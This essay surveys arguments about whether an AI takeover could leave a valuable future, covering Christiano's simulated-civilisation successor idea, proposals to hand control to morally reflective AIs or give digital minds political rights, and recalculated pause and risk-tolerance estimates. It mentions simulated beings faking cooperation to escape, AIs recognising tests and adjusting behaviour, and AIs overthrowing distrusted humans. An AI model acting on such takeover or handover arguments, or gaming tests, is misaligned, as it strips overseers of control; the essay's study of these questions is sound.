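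He also disagrees with the many alignment researchers who assume that no unaligned AI could be a good successor. His first reason is the golden rule. He would be reluctant to harm the people of Alpha Centauri for our benefit, for much the same reasons he would be reluctant to let one country harm another. If people run a large risk of extinction because they refuse to build any AI with its own goals, they might be treating a possible civilisation as they wouldn't want others to treat ours.

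This argument works best if the AI comes from the same sort of process that produced us. In that case, someone who didn't yet know which species would evolve on Earth couldn't have said whether it would have our values or the AI's. But an AI trained to predict text and complete tasks comes from a very different process, and Christiano acknowledges that this makes the comparison confusing.

### A civilisation raised inside a computer

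To show that at least one unaligned AI could be a good successor, Christiano imagines an AI that resembles us as closely as possible:

1. People simulate a planet like Earth and let life evolve on it.
2. They keep waiting or restarting until evolution produces a civilisation of roughly human intelligence.
3. Just before that civilisation reaches our level of technology, they show it the real world and hand over control.

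The simulated people would be no wiser than we are, but they would be safer. They might run a thousand times faster than biological humans, and an ecological disaster on Earth wouldn't kill them. They would still have to build advanced AI safely, but they would be able to think as fast as the AIs they supervised.

Suppose every civilisation in a very large universe did this. Each would give up its own world, and a simulated version of it would receive a world somewhere else. Christiano compares this to musical chairs. Civilisations with the same values would control the same number of worlds as before, but nobody would have run the 10% risk of extinction.

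The problem is that some civilisations would accept a new world without giving up their own. Suppose that ten cooperative civilisations and ten selfish ones each have one world, and that building AI carries a 10% chance of ruining the builder's world. The table shows how many worlds each group would control on average.

| What the cooperative civilisations do | Worlds they control | Worlds the selfish ones control |
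|---|---|---|
| Build their own AI | 9 | 9 |
| Hand over to any simulated civilisation, half of which are selfish | 5 | 14 |
| Hand over only to cooperative ones | 10 | 9 |

Christiano therefore proposes testing each simulated civilisation to see whether it would make the same offer to somebody else, and releasing only those that would. If one in ten passed, the search would need about ten times the resources. He thinks the test might not require simulating a whole society, since the behaviour of individuals and groups facing similar decisions could be enough to predict what the whole civilisation would do. He suggests that simulating 100,000 people might be enough for a civilisation like ours.

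He gives two reasons why a civilisation that cared only about its own values might take part. First, similar civilisations will probably reason alike, so if yours decides to hand over control, others probably will too, and some of them will hand it to a civilisation like yours. Second, you can't be sure that you aren't in one of the simulations. If you are, somebody outside may be deciding whether to release you based on whether you would hand over control yourself.

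Christiano calls the plan "hideously intractable" and doesn't expect anyone to carry it out. He means it as an existence proof. If this AI would be a good successor, many others probably would be too, and it becomes important to work out which ones.

### Chains of handovers

The simulated civilisation might later hand control to someone else, so its judgement matters as well as its values. One reader of the essay pictured civilisations as points on a graph, each with some probability of passing control to each of the others and some probability of ending the chain, for example by building aligned AI or going extinct.

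Suppose there are only two civilisations. A has a 60% chance of building aligned AI, a 10% chance of going extinct and a 30% chance of passing control to B. B has a 50% chance of building aligned AI, a 20% chance of going extinct and a 30% chance of passing control to A. If *a* and *b* are the chances of eventually reaching aligned AI when control starts with A and B respectively, then

a = 0.6 + 0.3b and b = 0.5 + 0.3a.

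Solving these gives about 82% for A and 75% for B. If each went extinct in the cases where it would have passed control, the figures would be 60% and 50%. Even if A valued B's success only half as much as its own, A's expected value would be about 0.74, still higher than 0.60.

If B is less careful and passes control to a random civilisation with only a 10% chance of success, B's figure falls to 53% and A's to about 76%, although A has done nothing differently. The reader concluded that a civilisation should look for successors that are careful about their own successors. One approach would be to find an easily recognised group whose members have a fair chance of solving alignment and otherwise mostly pass control to each other.

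The same reader doubted that anyone could make these predictions. A computer running a perfect simulation of another civilisation must be more powerful than any computer inside it, so perfect simulation would only allow control to pass to smaller civilisations. People would have to predict aliens' behaviour from something less than a full simulation. That might be about as hard as aligning AI, and the same skill might let people build an aligned AI instead. Christiano thought prediction looked easier, because people able to rerun evolution could test the aliens in a huge range of situations and even recruit some of them to explain the others.

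### How far the argument reaches

Some readers thought that Christiano had only found another kind of aligned AI, because if we would be glad for a simulated civilisation to have the universe, its values must already agree with ours on some level. They are right if alignment means having values we approve of. The narrow definition is still useful, because getting an AI to do what you want is a different task from creating one whose own goals are good, and people might succeed at one after failing at the other.

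The argument from cooperation depends on civilisations' choices being correlated. Suppose that your civilisation and one other each face a 10% risk of ruin, and that you value a world run by them half as much as one run by you. If your choices match, handing over removes the risk to both worlds, a gain of 0.15 by your values. If they will do the same thing whatever you choose, you give up a 90% chance of a world worth 1 for a world worth 0.5, a loss of 0.4. Handing over is then worthwhile only if you are more than about 73% confident that your choices match. The threshold rises to 90% if their world is worth nothing to you, and falls to about 36% if it is worth 0.8. The less you value what your successor would do, the more confident you need to be in an untested theory about how distant civilisations make decisions.

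Christiano's test has a further problem for total utilitarians, because it identifies civilisations that are willing to swap worlds, and these might not care about welfare. A civilisation devoted to squiggles could pass. One reader distinguished successors that are good directly, because of what they do with our part of the universe, from those that are good indirectly, because handing over to them leads somebody elsewhere to hand over to a civilisation like ours. Christiano was weakly inclined to care more about the indirect kind. But v measures only direct value, so a successor could pass his test and still have a v near 0.

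A 2023 analysis from AI Safety Camp, a research training programme, notes that Christiano's essay relies heavily on the word "nice" without defining it precisely. The analysis was written with help from GPT-4, which defined niceness with a list including kindness, fairness and humility. The analysis points out that such virtues may be specific to vulnerable creatures that have to live together. It also warns that a simulated civilisation could fake cooperation to escape, and that its members would probably be able to suffer. If they ran simulations of their own, the suffering would multiply. The analysis also asks for a better justification of Christiano's threshold of a 10% risk of extinction, which he didn't explain.

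Good successors may still be possible, but the example Christiano defends most carefully is a society of evolved beings, so it provides very little evidence about AIs made by present methods. He told 80,000 Hours that the simulations probably don't matter, and that the important question is how valuable an AI would be if its values came from a process only loosely similar to the one that produced ours.

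He considers finding a good successor a backup plan. Even if people knew how to build one, he would prefer aligned AI, because it would let them keep thinking before they did anything irreversible. The backup becomes more attractive as the chance of aligning AI falls. Suppose an attempt at alignment has a 50% chance of failing, and a failure would achieve 25% of the value of aligned AI. The attempt would then achieve 62.5% of that value on average, so a successor that would achieve 70% would be the better choice, although it falls well short of his 90% standard.

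### Handing over to AIs that do moral philosophy

A more recent proposal, *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), starts from AIs that people have already aligned. It argues that humans should eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions, provided those AIs think carefully about ethics and change their minds in response to good arguments. There should first be strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming. They should also be much more intelligent than people, have stable preferences, be good at philosophy and be unwilling to lock in their current values. Before taking on bigger decisions, they should have succeeded in lower-stakes roles, such as running a company.

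Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future run as a compromise between reasonable moral views would have less than 10% of the value of one run according to the correct view, if there is one. A future not steered by any moral view, which the essay expects if humans keep control, would have less than 10% of the value of the compromise. If both figures are 10%, a future under human control has 1% of the value of the best future. A handover with a 2% chance of producing the best future and a 98% chance of producing nothing of value would then have a higher expected value than keeping control forever.

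Few people would accept that gamble, and the essay's conditions rule out rushing into it. The calculation mostly shows how much the argument relies on a very low estimate of what humans would achieve. Even on that estimate, testing the AIs first would be better if waiting could raise the chance of success.

The essay suggests that giving digital minds political rights is one promising way to hand over control. They could become so numerous that they would eventually make nearly all decisions. This is close to the outcome Christiano fears, in which AIs win power by appearing to deserve it. The difference is whether people have checked the AIs' goals first, and a campaign for equal rights might make it hard to insist on that check.

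### Making a takeover less bad

Finding a good successor wouldn't by itself raise v, because deliberately choosing a successor is different from losing control to one. But if developers knew which goals would make an AI a better successor, they could try to instil those goals as insurance in case they failed to control it.

The formula for the future's expected value, 1 − p(1 − v), shows what this would be worth. If p is 0.2 and v is 0, the expected value is 0.8. Raising v to 0.1 gives

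1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.82.

Lowering p to 0.18 while v stays at 0 also gives 0.82, so raising v from 0 to 0.1 is worth as much as cutting the risk of takeover by two percentage points. The same increase in v would be worth half a point if p were 0.05, and nine points if p were 0.9. People who expect a takeover despite efforts to prevent it therefore have the most to gain from working on v.

Developers could raise v to 0.1 by improving only one in nine possible takeovers, if those produced successors that just met Christiano's standard of 0.9 and the rest remained worthless.

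The fail-safe approach that Lukas Gloor proposed at the Foundational Research Institute aims mainly to keep v from falling below zero. Chi Nguyen's *AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI* (2024) collects a wider range of proposals. Nguyen reasons that some desirable traits might be no harder to train than obedience, so developers could try many simple measures and hope that a few work. The table gives the likely effect of several such proposals on v for a total utilitarian.

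| Proposal | What it guards against | Likely effect on v |
|---|---|---|
| Train AIs not to be spiteful | AIs that want to frustrate others for its own sake | Prevents some futures worse than nothing |
| Check instructions for reversed meanings | AIs that pursue the opposite of what people value | Prevents some futures worse than nothing |
| Give AIs some concern for living humans | AIs that kill or impoverish everyone on Earth | Almost none, since Earth is such a small part of the total |
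| Make AIs' preferences easier to satisfy | Conflict with aliens or other AIs | Positive if the others would use resources well |
| Give AIs diminishing returns to resources | AIs that spend everything on one goal | Positive if they also care somewhat about good lives |

Spite might develop from a sense of justice, which people admire. Many people want wrongdoers to suffer for the sake of justice, and Nguyen worries that AIs could learn an extreme version of this from human writing. In an example that Nguyen admits is cherry-picked, GPT-4 recommended punishing Hitler with 6.3 billion years of solitary confinement if we could bring him back to life and keep him alive forever. An AI that had this idea of justice and controlled a galaxy could make v negative.

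A small slip could reverse the meaning of an instruction. Someone might tell a powerful AI never to do anything that humanity would approve of, when they meant "disapprove of". OpenAI reported that a reversal of this general kind happened while it was training GPT-2, an early language model. Nguyen isn't sure that such an error could cause an astronomical disaster, because the AI would probably behave so badly that developers would notice. But it would take little effort to have another AI check important instructions.

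Some proposals could lower p as well as raise v. Nguyen imagines an unaligned AI that only wants a little computing power to run train simulations. People would probably be glad to grant this in return for honesty, but an AI that had learned to distrust them might try to overthrow them instead. Treating AIs well during training and keeping promises to them could make cooperation more attractive, though this wouldn't work on an AI that wanted to control every star.

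The main difficulty is getting these traits to last. Lukas Finnveden, whose project ideas Nguyen draws on, notes that developers can train an AI to behave well only in situations they can create, and they can't create one in which it controls a galaxy. Training might produce a superficial fix that fails once the AI is in charge. He suggests studying which traits carry over to unfamiliar situations, and perhaps training several systems in different ways and deploying the one that does best on tests. He regards the second idea as a last resort, since the systems might recognise the tests and adjust their behaviour.

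Finnveden also doubts that developers could give AIs a large share of human values without also being able to make them safe. If he is right, developers who can raise v substantially will usually be able to prevent a takeover too. Simple traits, such as a lack of spite, might be easier to instil, so this work seems more likely to keep v from becoming negative than to bring it close to 1. Nguyen's own tentative guess, which has changed often, is that influencing AIs outside human control matters less than keeping AIs under control.

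Raising v could still be worth some delay. If p is 0.2 and each year of waiting loses 0.1% of the future's value, raising v from 0 to 0.1 would justify a pause of up to 24 years, even if the pause didn't make a takeover less likely.

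## Pause estimates recalculated with value in misaligned futures

Several writers have estimated whether a pause in AI development would be worthwhile, or how much risk is worth taking to get AI's benefits sooner. Most of them treat an AI takeover as worth nothing, or leave out everyone who isn't human or isn't yet alive. Adding v to their calculations changes some of the answers greatly and others hardly at all. The recalculated figures are calculated from published numbers, and the writers have not endorsed them.

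### A delay until 2100

A supporter of PauseAI, a movement that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, compared building superintelligence by 2034 with waiting until 2100, using inputs meant to be acceptable to AI optimists. The supporter valued a good outcome at $10²⁶, about the yearly output of a trillion Earths, and put its probability at 50% in 2034 and 70% in 2100. The 66-year delay was assigned a cost of $10²⁴, or 1% of a good outcome, to allow for the people who would die or suffer in the meantime. A bad outcome was counted as the loss of a trillion future human lives at $1 million each, or $10¹⁸, which is so small beside $10²⁶ that v is effectively 0.

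On these numbers, waiting is worth about $7 × 10²⁵ and rushing about $5 × 10²⁵. With v included, delaying is better if D(1 − v) is more than about 0.01. D is 0.2 here, so v must be below about 0.95. If waiting lowered the risk by 50 percentage points, v could be as high as 0.98. If it lowered a small risk by only two percentage points, v would have to be below 0.5.

A reader objected that if paperclip maximisers have even a little value, a universe full of them has a lot. The writer replied that anyone who thinks such an outcome is good could use the same formula to justify rushing. That reply concedes too much, because even if a takeover led to a very good future, worth 80% as much as the human one, the 66-year delay would still be the better choice.

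The 1% cost also heavily favors the case for speed. At 170,000 deaths a day, the figure Bostrom uses, about 4.1 billion people would die in 66 years. A cost of $10²⁴ is then roughly $240 trillion per death, even though the calculation values future lives at $1 million each. If each death also cost $1 million, the delay would be worthwhile unless v were within about two ten-billionths of 1.

The reader's other objection, that civilisation might collapse during the delay, matters more. If some unrelated danger had a 0.1% chance each year of ending civilisation, and only AI could remove it, the delay would reduce the future's value by about a further 6%. Delaying would then be worthwhile only if v were below about 0.67.

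### Deaths now and lives later

Barnett's estimate of the harm from a pause starts with lives instead of dollars. He considers a ten-year pause that halves a 2% existential risk, and estimates that about 680 million people would die for lack of the medicine that AI would have provided. If the catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people alive, lowering the risk by one percentage point saves 82 million lives in expectation. Someone who counts only living people should therefore reject this pause, since it would cause about eight times as many deaths as it prevents.

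The answer can change once future lives count. Suppose that every death and every future life that never happens count equally, and that F people would live in the future under human control. The pause breaks even when

0.01 × [8.2 billion + (1 − v)F] = 680 million,

which means that (1 − v)F is about 60 billion.

| Future lives under human control (F) | The pause is worthwhile if v is below |
|---|---|
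| 60 billion | 0 |
| 100 billion | 0.4 |
| 1 trillion | 0.94 |
| 10¹⁵ | 0.99994 |

Ten billion people on Earth, each living for a century, would add up to 100 billion lives in a thousand years. Someone who expects humanity to last about that long and never leave Earth therefore needs to know v quite accurately to judge Barnett's pause. A rough estimate of v is enough for someone who expects people to settle even a few thousand other solar systems, unless v might be above 1.

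Counting every death equally is crude, because a person who dies during the pause has already lived part of their life, while a life that never happens is lost entirely. Whether the takeover would kill the people alive at the time makes less difference. If it killed nobody, (1 − v)F would have to be 68 billion instead of 60 billion, and with 100 billion future lives the limit on v would fall from 0.4 to 0.32.

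The size of the risk reduction matters much more. If the ten-year pause lowered the risk by more than about 8.3 percentage points, it would save more living people than would die because of the delay, so it could be justified without counting future lives.

### How much risk a year of delay is worth

In an online exchange with Barnett, Greenblatt said that a well-timed pause or slowdown of five years could easily reduce existential risk by a huge amount, perhaps by half. Barnett doubted that even a long delay would reduce it by more than a tiny amount. If the risk starts at 20%, halving it over five years lowers it by an average of two percentage points a year, compared with a tenth of a point in Barnett's example.

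They also discussed how large the reduction would have to be to justify a year's wait.

| Whose estimate | What it represents | Risk reduction needed per year of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | His own values, if human deaths are the only cost of delay | 0.002 percentage points |
| A third participant | What society would endorse | About 0.01 points |
| Greenblatt | His overall view, including other dangers during the delay | About 0.1 points |
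| Greenblatt | Common-sense morality | Nearer 0.1 points than 1 |
| Barnett | Common-sense morality | Nearer 1 point than 0.1 |

Barnett based his figure on how people behave. Governments and families spend vastly more on health care than on preventing human extinction, and he thought people who cared a lot about the distant future would save more and have more children. Greenblatt replied that people also spend very little on research into ageing, so the same method suggests they don't much mind dying old. He started instead from the death rate of Americans in their thirties, about 0.25% a year, and roughly halved it to allow for people's greater concern for children. Barnett answered that much ordinary medicine already slows the damage from ageing, and that people would eagerly buy a treatment that worked. Greenblatt partly accepted this.

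Neither argument is strong evidence about how people would choose, because nobody has offered them the choice. The third participant would have been extremely surprised if any government knowingly accepted a 0.1% risk of extinction to get advanced AI a year sooner.

v affects Greenblatt's two personal figures differently. About 0.7% of people die each year, so his figure of 0.002 points implies that he considers an existential catastrophe about 350 times as bad as the death of everyone now alive. Nearly all of that badness is lost future value. If his figure assumes a v of 0.2, the middle of his range for AIs that have taken over, then raising v to 0.9 would increase it to about 0.016 points. At a v of 1, only the deaths of living people would remain, and the figure would be about 0.7 points, close to Barnett's.

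His figure of 0.1 points depends much less on v. He imagined a government that was already delaying AI to make it safer, and guessed that each year there was about a 1% chance of a shock, such as a war or a pandemic, that might leave less careful people in charge of AI development. If the main downside of waiting is a higher chance of takeover later, v affects the downside and the benefit equally, because a good successor would make a takeover less bad whether people had rushed or waited too long.

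### Economic models that count only human welfare

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk is worth accepting for faster growth. He starts with an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. People decide how long to run it. Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption, and this multiple rises as they get richer, because they value life more and extra spending less. Jones shows that people should stop running the AI when the multiple equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, here 10.

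How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, consumption has to rise 55-fold before the multiple reaches 10. That takes 40 years, with a one-in-three risk of extinction along the way. If welfare instead approaches a ceiling, as in many economic models, a 57% rise in consumption can be enough. People then stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the ratio is only 5, so they should never start.

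One extension of this model adds a six-month pause, during which safety research cuts the yearly risk by a twentieth or a tenth. With AI-driven growth of 30% a year, the pause lowers welfare in most cases considered, because people discount the growth they have to wait for. It helps only when extra consumption keeps much of its value and either the discount rate is low or the pause cuts the risk by a tenth. The largest gain is about 3% of the future's discounted value. A positive v would tend to reduce these gains, because the catastrophe that the pause helps to prevent would be less bad.

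Jones's richer model treats extinction as a single risk that people take when they adopt AI. If AI raises growth from 2% to 10% and does nothing else, the highest acceptable risk is 35% with nearly logarithmic utility, and 4.9% or 1.9% in two versions where welfare has a ceiling. Even infinite consumption raises those last two figures only to 7.1% and 2.6%. Longer lives matter much more. If AI halves the death rate as well as raising growth to 10%, the acceptable risks rise from 4.9% and 1.9% to 29% and 26.5%, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra spending does.

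Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find far lower tolerable risks. They ask what risk of extinction a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for an economy fully automated by AI. In a central case, with 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the limit is a 0.28% risk of immediate extinction. (Their text gives 0.0028%, but their table lists a probability of 0.0028.) With logarithmic utility the limit is 45%, and with a lower ceiling on welfare it is about one in 87,000. In the central case, the planner would also accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after AI took control.

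The central figure is so low because people in this model have little to gain. A limit of 0.28% means that a future without advanced AI has 99.7% of the welfare of a future with perfectly aligned AI. Bostrom's astronomical waste argument, by contrast, assumes that almost all possible welfare is still to come.

Both models set v to 0. Jones gives death a utility of zero and includes no successors. Growiec and Prettner call their welfare measure "human-centric", and a future of paperclips adds nothing to it. Yet they model the paperclip maximiser's goal using the same utility function they use for people, with paperclips replacing human consumption. A preference utilitarian who counted the AI's satisfaction equally would set v to 1 and accept any risk.

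Including the value of a misaligned future in these models divides the tolerable risk by (1 − v), where v is that value as a fraction of the value of a future with successful AI.

| Model and assumptions | Tolerable risk at v = 0 | At v = 0.5 | At v = 0.9 | Any risk is acceptable once v reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, 10% growth, nearly logarithmic utility | 35% | 70% | Any | 0.65 |
| Jones, 10% growth, welfare has a ceiling | 4.9% | 9.8% | 49% | 0.951 |
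| Jones, the same with the death rate halved | 29% | 58% | Any | 0.71 |
| Growiec and Prettner, central case | 0.28% | 0.56% | 2.8% | 0.997 |

But if digital minds count after a takeover, they also count in the future with aligned AI, which would then be worth more than it is in these models. If happy digital minds made that future ten times as valuable and could never exist without advanced AI, the tolerable risks of 4.9% and 0.28% would both rise to about 90%, even with v at 0.

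These models compare advanced AI with going without it forever, so that result doesn't make a 90% risk acceptable today. If waiting a decade would make the same AI safer, people could get most of the benefit at a lower risk. Jones notes that it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling, and only then do this sort of calculation.

In a later paper, *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI is coming and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. On his baseline assumptions, spending could remove up to half of a 1% risk of extinction, and the best policy is to spend 15.8% of national income on reducing that risk every year for ten years. For comparison, Americans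 gave up about 4% of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was roughly 0.3%.

Jones gets this result while giving no weight to future generations, so v has no effect on it. The result depends instead on whether a takeover would kill the people alive at the time. If there were only a 50% chance that it would, the 1% risk of takeover would be a 0.5% risk of death, for which he recommends spending 8.3% of national income. A total utilitarian who set v at 1 could therefore still support a very large safety programme to protect people alive today.

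### Bostrom's timing for people alive now

Bostrom applies the same concern for living people to the timing of AI. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who needs a risky operation. The patient can wait for surgeons to improve, but might die while waiting. Similarly, safety research makes launching superintelligence less dangerous each year, while people keep dying of old age and disease.

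The table gives some of the delays that maximise life expectancy in his basic model, where a successful launch raises it from 40 years to 1,400.

| Share of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
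| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best delay is short when safety research is very fast, because the danger soon passes, and often when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch in the model is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. Waiting another year would lower the risk by roughly two percentage points, but about 2.5% of people would die during that year, and four in five of them would have lived to benefit from a launch.

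Some results depend heavily on how people value their extra years. With an initial risk of 50% and research that removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, the basic model favours launching immediately. If people discount future years by 3% a year, the best delay becomes 29 years, because centuries of extra life are then worth much less to them. If life after a successful launch would also be twice as good, launching immediately is once again best. If each extra year matters less to people the more years they already have, the best delay is 4.4 years.

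Bostrom also considers when a pause should happen. Until human-level AI exists, safety researchers must work on weaker systems that may differ from it in important ways. Once it exists, they can study the real system and use it to help with their research. He therefore expects very rapid safety progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and slower progress after that. In many of his scenarios, it is best to reach human-level AI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

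The best length for a pause also depends on what people learn during it and on who is waiting. If safety tests keep failing, it makes sense to wait longer than planned. People who are old, ill or poor have more reason to want an early launch than people who are young and comfortable, so giving extra weight to the worst-off shortens the best pause. A treatment that greatly slowed ageing would lengthen it. If ageing slowed by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for safer AI would expose people to less risk of death than waiting ten years does now.

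v plays no part in any of this. Bostrom counts only people who already exist, assumes that a failed launch kills them all, and sets aside digital minds as one of several "arcane" considerations.

But how AIs treated survivors would matter even if v were 0. Suppose AIs that took over had a 3% chance of sparing everyone and giving them the 1,400-year lives that Bostrom associates with success. Launching immediately would then give people a longer life expectancy than never launching, however likely a takeover was. The AIs could do this with one planet's resources and waste those of all other star systems.

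Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations for later work, but his assumption about safety research allows a rough version of that analysis. Suppose the initial risk is 50%, research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year indefinitely, and a total utilitarian wants to maximise the value of the whole future.

| v | Risk at which to launch, if a year's delay loses 0.1% of the future | Best delay in that case | Best delay if a year loses a billionth |
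|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% | 38 years | 169 years |
| 0.5 | 1.9% | 31 years | 162 years |
| 0.9 | 9.4% | 16 years | 147 years |
| 0.95 | 19% | 9 years | 140 years |

Changing v affects these delays much less than it affects the longest delay worth accepting, which shrinks roughly in proportion to (1 − v). Most of the benefit of waiting comes early, when research removes several percentage points of risk a year, so those early years of delay are worthwhile unless v is very close to 1. Halving the loss from a takeover shortens the best delay by only about six and a half years. In the last row, a total utilitarian facing a yearly loss of 0.1% should wait about as long as Bostrom recommends for the sake of people now alive.

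### Whether living people would accept the risk

The sharpest criticism of Bostrom's paper comes from Haggstrom in *Full speed ahead!*, who says Bostrom greatly influenced his own thinking about AI. He objects that the paper considers only living people, especially since Bostrom's earlier work did so much to make the distant future seem important. Bostrom says his analysis covers only one perspective, but Haggstrom thinks this caveat lets him disown reckless conclusions while still publicising them. He also holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first.

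Haggstrom also argues that people care about more than their own well-being. He cares about future generations, but Bostrom's discussion of concern for others covers only people alive today. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for the chance to live to 1,000. Greenblatt guesses that most people would delay AI indefinitely if they expected it to kill somewhere between 5% and 20% of humanity, even if the delay made it no safer. That is also far more cautious than Bostrom's model.

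Haggstrom points out that immediate launch is sometimes optimal in Bostrom's model even at a 95% risk of catastrophe. In the basic model, this happens only when safety research achieves nothing. If research removes even 1% of the remaining risk each year, the best delay at that risk is 14 years. Most of the paper's results are therefore less reckless than the example suggests, but the model still allows launch at a 19% risk of killing everyone, which most people would consider far from cautious.

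His strongest objection is about consent. He would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built superintelligence, and he complains that Bostrom never mentions this. A gain in life expectancy can't replace consent, just as a surgeon needs a patient's permission even when the operation would probably help. Consent matters for a long pause too, since some people would die waiting for treatments they would have risked a great deal to get. A fair vote would therefore have to offer both a long pause and building superintelligence as choices.

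An analysis that ignores the interests of people not yet born can still depend on v if it counts living people's wishes for the future. But v would then have to be judged by those people's standards. Many of them might want their grandchildren to inherit the world and put no value on happy AIs, so their v could be near 0 even if a total utilitarian's was near 1.

### When v can reverse the result

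How high v must be to reverse an estimate's conclusion depends on a ratio, B. Its numerator is the future value the pause is expected to save if a takeover would leave nothing of value, and its denominator is the pause's losses minus any living people it would save. The conclusion reverses when v exceeds 1 − 1/B. B is about 20 in the PauseAI supporter's calculation, so v would have to exceed about 0.95. For Barnett's pause with 100 billion future lives, B is only about 1.7, so a v of about 0.4 is enough.

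Estimates are therefore sensitive to v when B is fairly small, which happens if humanity's future is short, if waiting exposes civilisation to other serious dangers, or if a pause barely improves safety. When the future is astronomically large and delay loses only a tiny share of it, B is in the millions or more, and only a v of practically 1 or higher would change the answer. The economic models become sensitive to v once they count AIs' welfare, but they compare having AI with never having it, so they can't show how long to wait.

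v makes no difference to estimates that count only the interests of people now alive, such as Bostrom's timing model and Jones's spending model. It also can't overturn a pause that saves more living people than it costs, as long as v is no higher than 1. At present death rates, that requires a fall in the risk of human extinction of roughly 0.8 percentage points for each year of delay. Greenblatt's five-year pause would easily achieve this if the risk were 20% and a takeover would kill everyone, and Barnett's ten-year pause would not come close.
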